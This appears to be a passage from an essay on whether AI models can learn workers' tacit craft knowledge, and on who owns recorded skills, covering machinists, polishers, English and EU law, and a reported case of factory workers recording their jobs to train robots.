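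Collins and Thorne also deny that language models have become better at reasoning. In 2023 ChatGPT failed on a variation of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle, and about a year later such programs solved it. They attribute the improvement to what people had written about the variation in the meantime, or to corrections people had made by hand.

The best reply to Collins and Thorne's explanation is that human writing is no longer the only source of improvement. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, so a model can learn from its own successful attempts. Models have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so the proofs cannot have been in human writing. The explanation may fit particular puzzles, but it doesn't explain in general why models improve.

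Collins and Thorne's point about spoken knowledge is stronger, and it applies to a workshop, where people write down even less than physicists do. But it concerns what models have access to, which can change. Collins and Thorne say that models can increasingly handle speech and that somebody could place one inside a group of experts. They doubt that listening would be enough, because a newcomer also needs a structured apprenticeship in the wider field. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still felt that he lacked a training in physics. They also worry that nobody would control which conversations a model learned from, the way scientists control who belongs to their groups.

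A machinist may know what surface finish a regular customer will accept. A model with access to the firm's emails and records of returned parts could probably find the pattern in that customer's complaints and detect when it changed. It would not have what the customer said on the telephone unless the firm recorded the calls. A new customer's preferences would be harder to predict, for both the model and the machinist. Finding such patterns falls short of belonging to a community, but it might be enough to decide whether a customer will accept a part's finish.

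### Who owns a recorded skill

A machinist can take a method she keeps in her head to another job, but a recording of her work stays with the firm. Record-playback raised the same issue in the 1940s, but a policy fitted to recordings may also do similar jobs that the worker never demonstrated. The British polishing group asked, but did not answer, who owns the recorded data and the relationships that a program infers from it, and who has the right to see and use them.

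The law was not written with machines that copy a worker's skill in mind. In England, workers who leave a firm may normally go on using the general skill and knowledge they gained there, but not the firm's trade secrets. This gives them no share in a copy of their skill. Under European Union data protection law, a video of an identifiable worker is personal data, so the firm must tell the worker how it will use the video. EU regulators doubt that employees can freely consent, since they may fear the consequences of refusing.

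Firms take the same question seriously when the data are their own. Hoang and colleagues designed their system to run on a firm's own computers, partly to avoid sending confidential production details to an outside company.

Hadid and Khandekar (2026), in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that factory workers in India were being asked to wear GoPro cameras and record how they did their jobs. The ultimate goal was to train robots to take over the work, and the journalists left open whether this would succeed. Cameras are a cheap way to collect many demonstrations, but they show where the hands go and not how hard they press, which was one of the things that mattered most in polishing the spacecraft cabin.

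In an invented example, a polisher earning £25 an hour spends 20 hours recording demonstrations that nobody else could have supplied, and the firm pays her £500 in ordinary wages. If a robot trained on the recordings then does 2,000 hours of polishing a year, the firm saves £50,000 a year in wages, before the cost of the robot. Her pay for the demonstrations is one percent of the first year's saving.

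A firm could tell workers beforehand what the recordings are for and offer them a fee, a share of the savings or a guarantee of other work. It would have a practical reason to do so as well as a moral one. Workers who suspect that they are training their replacements can easily leave out their best techniques while being recorded, and the program will then learn only the standard procedure.
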